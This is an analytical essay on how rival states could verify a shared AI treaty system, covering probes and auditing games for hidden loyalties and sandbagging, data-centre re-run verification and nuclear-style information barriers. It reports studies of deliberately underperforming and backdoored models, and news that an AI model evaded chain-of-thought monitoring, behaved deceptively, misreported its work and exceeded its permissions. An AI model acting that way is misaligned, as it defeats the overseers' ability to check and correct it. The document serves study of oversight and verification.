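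Tools that read activations helped mainly with the easier models. One model was secretly sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator discovered this in only 1 of 16 attempts using conversation alone, compared with 8 using a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features related to AI governance, and 14 using an activation oracle. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from demonstrations and then gone through stronger training against confessing. Success with these models averaged 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

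These figures don't include a false alarm rate, because every model had something to find. An investigator also counted as successful if it made nine wrong accusations and one right one, which would be a poor standard for two governments deciding whether to trust the same AI system.

Hollinsworth and colleagues measured false alarms in eight models that had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. For five of them, the probe scored a random false denial higher than a random honest one 90.4 to 99.7 per cent of the time. Earlier researchers had found probes ineffective on seven of the eight models. Across all eight, the probe did about as well as a simpler measure, which was how much more probability the model gave to admitting a lie than to denying it.

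One of the models steered business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. When the model's instructions described the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94 per cent of its false denials and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of its honest ones. When the instructions described the user as a non-paying customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2 per cent of the same false denials. The loyalty was still in the weights but dormant. A treaty verifier with a dormant loyalty could pass an inspection in the same way.

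In the experiment most like a contest between states, the model builders were trying to defeat the inspectors. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave a small team of inspectors five models, two of which deliberately underperformed in tests. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, the inspectors had judged only one model correctly. They missed one of the two underperformers and flagged all three honest models, partly because the builders had given the models odd but harmless habits. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they judged two correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 that coin tosses would get right on average.

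Retraining was better at fixing the underperformance than at detecting it. Training on a single correct example of the task restored an underperforming model's full ability. But retraining sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming. Retraining would be harder to use on a biased verifier, because the two states would first have to agree on which verdicts were correct.

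### Why inspection is harder between states

As with backdoor scanners, the state that built the model could test it against any published method before handing it over. China could develop its own methods in secret and use them to decide whether to rely on an American system, but it would struggle to convince Washington with results from a method that no American had examined.

Sheshadri and colleagues added their behaviours to a finished model, and warn that this may make them easier to find than behaviours that emerge more diffusely. A state that builds a model could instil a loyalty earlier in training, which might make it harder to find.

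Finding one loyalty is easier than showing that there are none. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each plausible beneficiary with each condition that might activate a loyalty, and comparing the results with those for other beneficiaries. With 50 beneficiaries, 1,000 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, that would take a million conversations. China could cut the total to 20,000 by testing only for loyalty to the United States, but it would still have to guess the conditions. In their tests, auditors who knew the beneficiary but not the condition succeeded at most 17 per cent of the time.

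A test can also create the behaviour it is meant to detect. When the auditors knew both the beneficiary and the condition and steered conversations towards them, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers 70 per cent of the time, even before anyone had planted a loyalty in it. Lamerton and Roger suggest that looking inside the model may work better. For some models, though, the undetectable backdoor theorem shows that even an inspector with all the weights cannot be certain there is no backdoor.

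Another limitation of a probe for lies is that it detects only statements the model itself represents as false. If training had taught a verifier to read every ambiguous clause as an American lawyer would, it could rule for the United States without lying. Name-swapping tests would be more likely to expose that bias.

Both states would also have to accept the method used to inspect the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether probes could detect false answers to politically sensitive questions from models made in China. On all but the smallest model, the probes ranked false answers above truthful ones at least 98 per cent of the time. But the labels for which answers were false came from an American model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so Beijing could reproduce every activation and still reject the result because it disputed the labels.

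An activation oracle would also need to be inspected, since it is itself a trained model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training can leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts. Galke Poech (2026) writes in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* that current oracles don't provide the confidence estimate an auditor needs. Two governments could therefore get the same answer from an oracle and disagree about whether to believe it. In Taylor and colleagues' game, a referee scored how clearly the inspectors' evidence supported their accusations, so two rival states would first have to agree on a referee.

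### The builders' own doubts

The state that builds the system might offer to vouch for it, but OpenAI's statements from September 2026 suggest that even an honest builder couldn't do so fully. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that this has become harder. Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes there, and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. The model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

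OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. A model can therefore behave better in tests while becoming harder to check. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought. That need could grow if other companies extend Astra's design until a model's reasoning is completely opaque to people, as several safety experts feared (Fortune, 2026). Probes could still help then, because they don't need written reasoning.

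Later that month, OpenAI shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause. The company still needed to investigate even though it had the weights, the training data and the engineers who made the model.

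OpenAI caught these faults before release, which counts in favour of testing. Neither report suggests that anyone planted them. But a builder could truthfully say it had planted nothing and still be wrong about how its system would behave, so the builder state would have its own reasons to want an inspection.

### Results that both sides can repeat

Open weights would let each state check the other's findings. If an American and a Chinese laboratory run the same input through the same weights, they should get the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. Each laboratory can then train its own probes on its own examples, so neither has to trust the other's tools. If their results agree, it would be hard to dismiss them as one government's trick.

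The tools may also improve. Hollinsworth and colleagues used probes to catch AI agents pursuing hidden side tasks. The probes' accuracy kept rising as the researchers added training examples, and it was far higher on larger models than on the smallest ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues have released their data and probes, and Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and investigator, so laboratories in both countries could repeat the work.

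The states could also measure the error rates of each other's inspectors before relying on any finding. Each state could prepare 20 copies of the shared AI, plant loyalties in 10 of them and give all 20 to the other side's inspectors. Unlike Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, this test would measure false alarms as well as successes. It would need more copies to be of much use, because inspectors who correctly cleared all 10 copies without a planted loyalty could still have a false alarm rate as high as about 26 per cent.

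A suspicious reading can also lead to evidence that doesn't depend on the instrument. In the example about AI regulation, the investigator used the features to choose which subject to ask about, then exposed the bias with ordinary questions. If Chinese inspectors found a pair of records that produced an unfair verdict, American engineers could enter the same pair into their own copy and see the result.

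### What each finding would justify

Suppose China thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the verifier has a hidden loyalty, and has no other doubts about it. China uses a probe with the error rates from the Bird Labs test, and thinks an inspection has an even chance of activating the loyalty. The probe would then detect a real loyalty 48 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm 2 per cent of the time.

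A positive finding would raise the chance that the system has a hidden loyalty from 20 to about 86 per cent. That would justify suspending the system from binding decisions and searching for an input that makes it misbehave. It wouldn't justify accusing the United States of planting the loyalty, since a model can also acquire such a flaw by accident. If the false alarm rate were 50 per cent instead of 2, the same finding would leave the chance at about 19 per cent, which would justify almost no action.

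If inspectors found no hidden loyalty, the probability that the system is honest would rise from 0.80 to about 0.88. In the earlier examples, this probability had to be above 0.5 for a mediator and above 0.9 for an arbiter. China could therefore use the system as a mediator, but shouldn't yet agree to obey its rulings. The finding would apply only to the weights, languages and kinds of case that the inspectors had tested.

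A finding is disputed if one state reports a loyalty and the other can't reproduce it or rejects the labels behind it. A disputed finding would justify sending the affected kind of case to human arbitrators while both states repeat the test with their own tools. It shouldn't end the whole arrangement, because a state that expected to lose a case could then avoid the verdict by claiming to have found a loyalty. The states could agree in advance on a deadline, such as three months, for the accuser to produce an input that leads to an unfair verdict on both sides' copies. If the accuser failed, the system would resume hearing those cases.

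## Mutual audits of the making and the running of the system

A state would need a mutual audit to confirm that the machine issuing the rulings is running the approved weights. In a mutual audit, each state may inspect how the builder made the shared AI or how the system runs. Britain has tried something similar, but as a one-way inspection. Since 2010, British specialists have examined the code in equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, because British telephone networks were using it.

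### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Huawei opened and owned the Oxfordshire centre under an agreement with the British government. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes how each side protected itself. The 38 staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) decided which products were relevant to national security. Huawei's headquarters approved the building as a safe place to keep all the company's source code. The head of the NCSC chaired the oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

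In 2018 the centre completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. Many were basic, such as default passwords and weak cryptography. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Even so, the board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks, because an attacker from any country could exploit bad code and Huawei had no credible plan to fix it.

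The centre also struggled to show that it was inspecting the right code. Its staff read source code, but the networks ran compiled code, or binaries, so the staff tried to compile the source code themselves and compare the result with Huawei's binary. Huawei's build process made this very difficult. Its build machines contained leftovers from earlier products, some of its compilers could produce different output from the same code, and components with the same version number had different contents. The staff managed a repeatable build of one broadband product, but no British operator could install that version because it didn't fit the operators' existing networks.

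The matching finally improved in 2020, when the centre was ten years old. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei supplied eight builds that year that the centre could easily link to their source code. It also promised to do the same for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from that December.

The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and tightened the restrictions in May 2020. The NCSC feared the new rules would prevent it from giving enough assurance about some products, and in July it advised operators to stop buying them. The centre had to move to a new company that wasn't on the blacklist. In 2022 the UK government ordered 35 operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027 (*Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022). Work in Banbury continued,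 but no report on it had appeared since 2021, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*.

The arrangement lasted as long as it did partly because Huawei wanted British customers and so had a reason to open its code. An American firm might have no reason to open a shared AI to Chinese inspectors unless a treaty required it. The treaty would also need deadlines. In 2020, Huawei was late in meeting six of the centre's nine requests for hardware, and the HCSEC Oversight Board accepted the delays because they had done no harm. Hostile states could see similar delays as concealment.

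### Auditing how the system was made

An audit of a shared AI would start with the records of its training. Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a rule that two governments might adopt. Developers would give an independent body a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, for every saved copy of a model and for the data used to train it. A hash doesn't reveal the file's contents, but if a developer later removed a poisoned document from the data, the data would no longer match its hash.

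The hashes can't show that the builder trained the model on that data. An inspector would have to repeat parts of the training to check. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that no technical means of verifying training exists yet, so current rules depend on what companies report about themselves.

Inspectors could also account for the builder's computing time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method in which a data centre lists everything its chips have done, inspectors check the list, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose a centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors can account for 7.1 million of them. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, the missing 100,000 chip-hours could perform about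 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is too little for a training run above the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. But fine-tuning a model with 120 billion weights on a billion tokens takes only about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, so the operator could easily use the missing time to train a hidden loyalty into the model.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also predicts that interviews and whistleblower programmes would work well. They might help most in detecting a loyalty that someone planted in the system on purpose, since at least one person would know about it.

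After training, both states would take a hash of the final weights, the standing instructions and the software that runs them. The hash would identify what they had approved, much as the source code in Banbury identified what the British had read. They would still have to check that the system in use matched the hash.

### Repeating the system's work

Inspectors could make that connection by running the approved weights on an input the system has already handled and checking whether the output matches. For example, if the verifier cleared a data centre in March, they could load the approved weights in June, enter the March records and compare the two rulings.

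As with repeated training, rounding makes an exact match difficult. A chip that keeps only three significant digits would round 100.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 to 100 twice would still give 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and adding 100 would give 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of such sums, and a small difference can change which word it produces.

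Cankaya argues that inspectors can reproduce the rounding if they know the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the work among chips and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so the operator has to log it. The inspectors can then imitate the original order of the sums on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small model with about 4 billion weights.

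### The Glass Perimeter

Cankaya's draft combines these re-runs with a way for two hostile states to monitor the same building. The design is also called the Glass Perimeter, because optical glass separates one side's electronics from the other's. Cankaya meant it for checking how a rival uses its data centres, but the two states could also use it to monitor a shared AI.

Suppose the shared AI runs in a guarded American data centre and communicates with the outside world through optical fibres. Engineers fit each fibre with a splitter, which sends one copy of the light to its destination and another to a Chinese-made device in the same building. The splitter can be as simple as two glass strands fused together. It contains no electronics, so inspectors from both countries can examine it under a microscope.

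The Chinese device computes a hash of each portion of traffic and sends only the hashes to Beijing. The United States needs proof that the device sends nothing else, so another splitter gives American computers a copy of the outgoing signal. They compute the hashes themselves and compare them with the ones in the signal. American equipment also converts the signal from light to electricity and back, and changes its timing, to remove any message hidden in the light or in the gaps between pulses. The Chinese device receives a copy of the converted signal, so it can confirm that the Americans haven't changed the hashes.

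The United States keeps the full traffic, along with a list of which hashes belong to which ruling. At any later time, China can choose some hashes at random. The United States must then put the data for those hashes into a sealed room in the same data centre. If the data is missing or produces a different hash, the United States has failed the check.

The room contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by each state and one by a third party. Each set repeats the computation with the approved weights. A result leaves the room only if all the sets agree. If nothing is wrong, the result can be just the hashes that China asked about. Neither government has to see the other's records.

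A state may not make chips that are both fast enough to repeat the work and simple enough to trust. Cankaya proposes using two machines. A small computer that the state trusts passes the input to a fast commercial chip but withholds the operator's claimed ruling, so a rigged chip can't copy it. The small computer then compares the two rulings itself. If the original machine and all the fast chips in the room shared the same flaw, they could still agree on a wrong result, so the design calls for separate suppliers and different software.

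Computers attach numbers to their network messages that can take almost any value, so an operator could also use them to smuggle information past the inspectors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that overwrites these numbers with random ones. Each state chooses a secret value and hands over a commitment to it, such as a hash, before either reveals its choice. The gateway then combines the two values to produce the random numbers, so neither state can control them.

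The Glass Perimeter doesn't cover machines outside the building. In a discussion of the draft, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objected that a government could build a secret data centre. Cankaya agreed that this was a very important problem but left it out of the design. The problem matters less for a shared AI than for a limit on training, because both states know where the agreed system is. However, a state could still use a hidden data centre to rehearse an attack on that system.

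### Whether both sides could trust one chip

Cankaya thinks researchers should give up on making a chip that two rival states both trust. A factory can sabotage a chip by changing the dopants, the impurities that determine how silicon conducts electricity. This adds no parts and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it. A 2026 survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Nuclear arms control researchers have worked on the problem for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

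*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* relies on the kind of chip that Cankaya considers unlikely. Its design puts each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which handles everything that goes in or out. The guarantee processor can use a secret key to sign a statement about what the AI chip did. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the processor erases the key and can destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

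For a shared AI, the guarantee processor could sign each ruling to confirm that the approved weights produced it, and block any other weights from running. The Glass Perimeter would detect a swapped model only after it had issued a ruling, and only if China picked that ruling to check. The enclosure would also reduce the need for guards in the building.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes making the device trustworthy by publishing the whole design and monitoring the supply chain until every party is satisfied. But publishing a design doesn't show that the factory followed it. The British had the same problem with Huawei. They could read its source code but didn't know whether its products ran that code. They could at least compile the code and compare the result with the software in the product. A state can't check a finished chip this way, and examining one closely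 may destroy it.

The proposal also lets governments require AI chips to receive a regular software update, for example every three months, or stop working. If both states had to approve each update, either could shut down the shared AI by refusing. If only one had to approve, the other would depend on it to keep the AI running.

For two hostile states, the Glass Perimeter seems the better starting point because each has to trust only its own chips and some glass. But it requires inspectors and guards inside the data centre, which a government might refuse. If the states later came to trust a guarantee processor, they could add it as another layer and keep the splitters.

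### What random checks can catch

Even a small number of re-runs can rule out widespread cheating. If a fraction p of all outputs is bad and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 per cent of outputs were bad, 300 random checks would find none of them only 5 per cent of the time. So if all 300 checks pass, the inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of outputs are bad. More generally, after n checks without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that the bad fraction is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean checks, the limit is 0.03 per cent. These limits hold whether the system produced a million outputs or a billion.

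The formula assumes that a re-run always exposes a bad output. If re-runs exposed only half of the bad outputs, the limit after 300 clean checks would be 2 per cent instead of 1.

A state that wanted to cheat on a treaty might need only one false ruling. The table shows what 10,000 random checks would achieve if the system had produced ten million outputs:

| Rigged outputs | Chance of catching at least one |
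|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.995% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0.1% |

If one of ten million outputs were rigged, inspectors would have to repeat 9.5 million of them to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

Cankaya relies partly on deterrence, arguing that a state has to avoid detection every time it cheats to keep its cheating secret. Deterrence works if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain from cheating. This works well against a state that has to cheat thousands of times, for example to hide a long training run. But if a single ruling concealed a forbidden military system and the chance of detection was 0.1 per cent, the penalty would have to be more than 1,000 times the gain, and no treaty could credibly include a penalty that large.

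The states could avoid the problem by checking every high-stakes output instead of a random sample. Most of the ten million outputs would be routine readings of chip logs. If 10,000 a year were binding rulings, inspectors could re-run all of them, about 27 a day, along with the readings each one depended on. A ruling would take effect only after its re-run matched. Inspectors would check the remaining routine outputs at random.

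Honest failures would complicate this. If a technical fault spoiled one honest re-run in 10,000, 10,000 checks would produce one false alarm on average. Cankaya points out that if governments excuse every mismatch as a fault, cheats can use the same excuse, but if they treat every mismatch as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. He suggests testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are common, and agreeing on steps that disclose progressively more information until the cause of a mismatch is clear. A device could also be rigged to send signals by failing, with each failure carrying one bit of information, so the states would need to limit how many failures they tolerate.

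A successful re-run proves only that the approved weights produced the ruling from the records they received. A backdoor in the weights would produce the same false ruling on the American, Chinese and third-party computers, so the check would pass. The check would also pass if a state had submitted false records. The states would therefore still need the tests for bias, the searches inside the weights, and a separate way to confirm the records.

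### How ready the parts are

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concluded in 2024 that most of the methods it surveyed would need years of research. Re-runs would require a computing centre that both sides trust, which the paper called "a tall order". Cankaya's sealed room is an attempt to meet that requirement with computers that each side trusts separately.

Devices that copy network traffic are the most mature part. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, has used 60 commercial devices to copy and time-stamp its traffic. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that copying the much heavier traffic between chips inside a data centre would be harder and would add roughly 0.2 to 1.5 per cent to the cost of the building. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration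 version of their gateway in a few months. Researchers have used a reprogrammed commercial switch to remove hidden messages from network traffic, but a treaty would probably need simpler, purpose-built hardware, which nobody had made when Cankaya wrote the draft.

Exact re-runs have worked on a small model, but Cankaya hasn't yet made the software efficient. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has begun testing a way to show that a machine has no room for a hidden second model. Inspectors fill the machine's memory with random data, then demand randomly chosen pieces of it within a deadline. If the machine had used some of the space for something else, it would have to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere and would miss the deadline. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that inspectors can tell from the network whether the data is in one server's memory or a neighbour's.

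A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof might eventually replace the sealed room. It lets an operator prove that it performed a computation correctly without revealing the private data. In one test, a single A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 300 proofs would take the chip about 67 hours, which is slow but feasible. Rounding is a larger difficulty, because these proofs work with whole numbers and nobody has yet reproduced a chip's exact rounding inside one.

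The guarantee processor is further from use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* expresses confidence that some version is feasible, but says early ones may have to compromise on security.

Researchers seem to be converging on something close to Cankaya's approach. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that participants at a workshop in Berkeley mostly agreed on a minimum version, which would add devices to existing data centres and use a separate cluster for the checks. But Cankaya is still inviting people to find mistakes in the draft, and doesn't consider the complete system ready for attack tests in a laboratory.

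*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that inspectors who can enter a data centre, count its chips and install cameras can often make up for verification methods that don't exist yet. Such inspections would be easier for a shared AI than for a whole industry. Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway for sites with 100,000 chips or more, but a system that handled only treaty business might fit into a few racks, which guards from both countries could watch day and night.

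## Keeping each side's secrets from the other

The Glass Perimeter would let both governments check which model is running without seeing each other's records. Keeping secrets is harder for a mediator, because what it tells one side depends on what the other has told it in confidence.

In the earlier mediation example, China would accept a limit as low as 5 × 10^23 FLOP and the United States one as high as 2 × 10^24. Both sides must reveal these figures to the mediator before it can tell that a deal is possible. But if China's figure leaked, the United States could refuse any limit above 5 × 10^23. If China expected a leak, it would bluff to the mediator just as it would in direct talks.

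A leak from a treaty verifier could do more lasting damage. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists what a monitor of AI training might learn, such as how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work. Daley draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that a rival could exploit such weaknesses in a later crisis or war.

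### How nuclear inspectors approached the problem

Nuclear arms inspectors face a similar problem. A warhead's radiation could show that it is genuine, but a full measurement would also reveal its design. An information barrier is a device that analyzes the secret data and releases only an agreed result, such as pass or fail.

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) designed an inspection system for material from nuclear weapons. In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, writes that the three parties looked for an instrument that could measure a weapon part freely without picking up anything secret. They found none, so they chose an information barrier that would check three properties of an object in a sealed container. The object had to contain plutonium, have at least ten times as much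 plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, and have a total plutonium mass above an agreed minimum.

They also protected the secrets by choosing an easier test that gave less assurance. They considered having inspectors confirm that an object was a warhead of a particular model, but this raised far greater security concerns. Under the system they chose, a pass would mean that the container held enough weapons-grade plutonium, whether or not it came from a warhead.

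The project's working group found no technical problem that would prevent inspections, and by November 2001 the two countries were close to a model agreement. But the new Bush and Putin administrations were less supportive, and the project ended in 2002. Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, argue that the model agreement could still serve as the basis for a real one.

### Certification and authentication

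The host, whose warhead is being measured, and the inspector must both trust the information barrier. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, distinguish certification, which gives the host confidence that the device can't leak secrets, from authentication, which gives the inspector confidence that the reading is true and that the host hasn't rigged the device.

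Certification and authentication can undermine each other. To certify a device, the host may examine it closely without the inspector present, which *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) calls a prime opportunity for tampering. If the inspector then takes the device away to authenticate it, the device may still contain the secret measurement. A shared AI that read Chinese records would raise the same conflict. China would want to certify that the system couldn't pass the records to the United States, and the United States would want to be sure that China hadn't tampered with the system during certification.

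Britain and Norway tried to avoid the conflict by building a device together, starting in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the partners designed it without discussing any weapon secrets. The device shows whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above a threshold. They tested it on plutonium samples at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the device worked in a laboratory, but that interpreting its results for an unknown object in a working facility was still difficult.

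In a 2010 exercise, Norwegians played inspectors at a British nuclear weapons site. For security reasons, their hosts withheld the building plans and wouldn't discuss how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors couldn't rule out the hosts faking a reading, so they never settled on an inspection strategy. Their doubt came from the secrecy around the device, so even a perfect information barrier would not have removed it. An American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011 also caused friction, partly because the monitors hadn't expected to have to justify their authentication checks, according to FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

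### An inspection device built from an Apple IIe

By 2019 no information barrier had been widely accepted, which Kütt and Glaser attributed to a lack of trust in the electronics. They built theirs from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one, and hobbyists have mapped its entire circuit. Nor is anyone in the 1970s likely to have hidden a switch in the processor to defeat an inspection device that did not yet exist.

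The device sorts gamma rays into 12 energy bands and compares the count in each band with the count from a reference object. It squares each difference, divides it by the reference count, and adds up the 12 results. If the total is above an agreed threshold, the object fails. In 300 measurements, the device clearly distinguished a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium added. An inspection would take two to three minutes.

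Kütt and Glaser used laboratory sources, not warheads, and the reference data for a real warhead would itself be secret. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out that old processors make authentication easier, but somebody still has to check the software. It describes an alternative that processes the secret signal with analogue circuits.

The component that passes on a language model's answer could be almost as simple as an Apple IIe, even though the model itself couldn't run on one. If this component could send only "yes" or "no", and only at fixed times, even a compromised model would have little opportunity to send anything else.

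### Comparing warheads without recording their design

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, argues that information barriers make inspection equipment more complex and harder for both sides to trust. It proposes a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof. The inspector starts with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, and the host claims that a second item is identical.

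The host prepares detectors that record neutrons as bubbles. It secretly loads each one with a negative image of the warhead, putting more bubbles where fewer neutrons will get through. For example, if 1,800 neutrons should reach one spot, the host puts 3,200 bubbles there. The inspector then passes neutrons through the item, which should bring every spot to about 5,000 bubbles. This uniform picture reveals nothing about the warhead's design.

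A host with a fake item could try to load one detector with the fake's negative. To prevent this, the inspector waits until the host has loaded the detectors, then chooses at random which one to use on which item. The host would have a 50 per cent chance of being caught in each round. After five rounds, its chance of escaping would be 1 in 32, which is consistent with the confidence of at least 95 per cent that Glaser and Goldston (2015) give.

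The results in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) came from calculations. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues later compared objects this way in an experiment, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*. The method still needs a genuine reference warhead, and it can only show whether two objects match. A mediator has to answer more open-ended questions, such as which inspection schedule would satisfy both governments.

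### Three designs for an AI

Cryptographic joint computation lets two governments calculate an answer without giving their secrets to anyone. Suppose they want to know only whether China's lowest acceptable limit is below the highest limit the United States would accept. American engineers write the comparison as a chain of simple logical steps, replace the possible values at each step with codes, and encrypt the tables that connect them. China obtains the codes for its own figure using a method that hides its choice from the Americans. China's computer then works through the tables using only the codes, and the two sides decode only the final yes or no.

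This method is fast for comparing two numbers but very slow for running a language model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites systems that took five to eight minutes to produce each token with a model of about 7 billion weights. At five minutes a token, a 300-token answer would take 25 hours. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, the same answer from a model 100 times larger would take more than three months.

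Sealed hardware is much faster. The chip encrypts the model's memory so that the machine's owner can't read it, and signs a statement of which model it ran. Duddu and He cite tests in which this added less than 7 per cent to the running costs. But everyone has to trust the chipmakers, and Duddu and He's prototype uses chips from two American companies, Intel and Nvidia. China would have the same objection to these chips as to the guarantee processors proposed for mutual audits.

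The machine's owner might also learn something from how long the model takes to answer. Duddu and He's model therefore always produces the same number of tokens, adding filler if necessary. The owner might see which records the model opened and infer what it was checking for. To hide this, the prototype reads all the records in the same order every time. This reduced an observer's success rate at guessing which record mattered from 63 per cent to 5 per cent. At about two seconds a record, though, reading 100,000 records would take more than two days.

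A trusted model would see both sides' secrets, give only an agreed kind of answer and then be erased. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose that the parties agree beforehand on the model, the exact question, the permitted inputs and the permitted answers. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data safely. The model reads the company's code and database but can answer only yes or no. They imagine running the model on a chip that inspectors could X-ray and compare with its blueprints. The chip would sit in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cutting the power would erase its memory.

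This design could handle documents in ordinary language, but its security depends on the model's behaviour and the enclosure around it, and it lacks the mathematical proofs that cryptography offers. If it ran in sealed hardware, the governments would again have to trust the chipmaker. Shumailov and colleagues noted in 2025 that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips couldn't guarantee that data would be erased, so operators would have to switch them off and on again between sessions. The parties would also have to agree on a host they all trusted.

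The model must also be able to do the task. In one test, Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, was right only 35 per cent of the time when it checked whether neighbouring points in a network had different colours. It did better at writing a program to make the check. A mediator could likewise leave arithmetic to a short program that both governments had read.

Erasure conflicts with the random re-runs used in a mutual audit, because inspectors need the original inputs to repeat a ruling. The governments could repeat the ruling before the system is erased. Or each government could keep its own inputs while the system keeps only their hashes, which inspectors could use to check that nobody had changed the inputs.

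### What honest answers give away

All three designs can hide the inputs, but an answer may still reveal them. Suppose the mediator proposes the midpoint between the two governments' figures, 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. The United States knows that its own figure is 2 × 10^24, so it can calculate that China's is 5 × 10^23. If the mediator instead chose a random figure between the two, the United States would learn only that China's minimum was no higher than the proposal. But both governments would have to accept that luck might give the other a better deal.

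A series of yes-or-no answers can reveal just as much. Suppose China's minimum could be any of 1,000 values, numbered in steps of 10^22 FLOP, and is actually 50. The United States keeps asking the mediator whether China would accept a particular limit:

| Limit asked about | Answer | Possible values for China's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Yes | 1–500 |
| 250 | Yes | 1–250 |
| 125 | Yes | 1–125 |
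| 63 | Yes | 1–63 |
| 32 | No | 33–63 |
| 48 | No | 49–63 |
| 56 | Yes | 49–56 |
| 52 | Yes | 49–52 |
| 50 | Yes | 49–50 |
| 49 | No | 50 |

Each answer roughly halves the possibilities, so ten answers can distinguish 2^10, or 1,024, values. The United States now knows China's figure exactly, even though the mediator never lied or quoted it.

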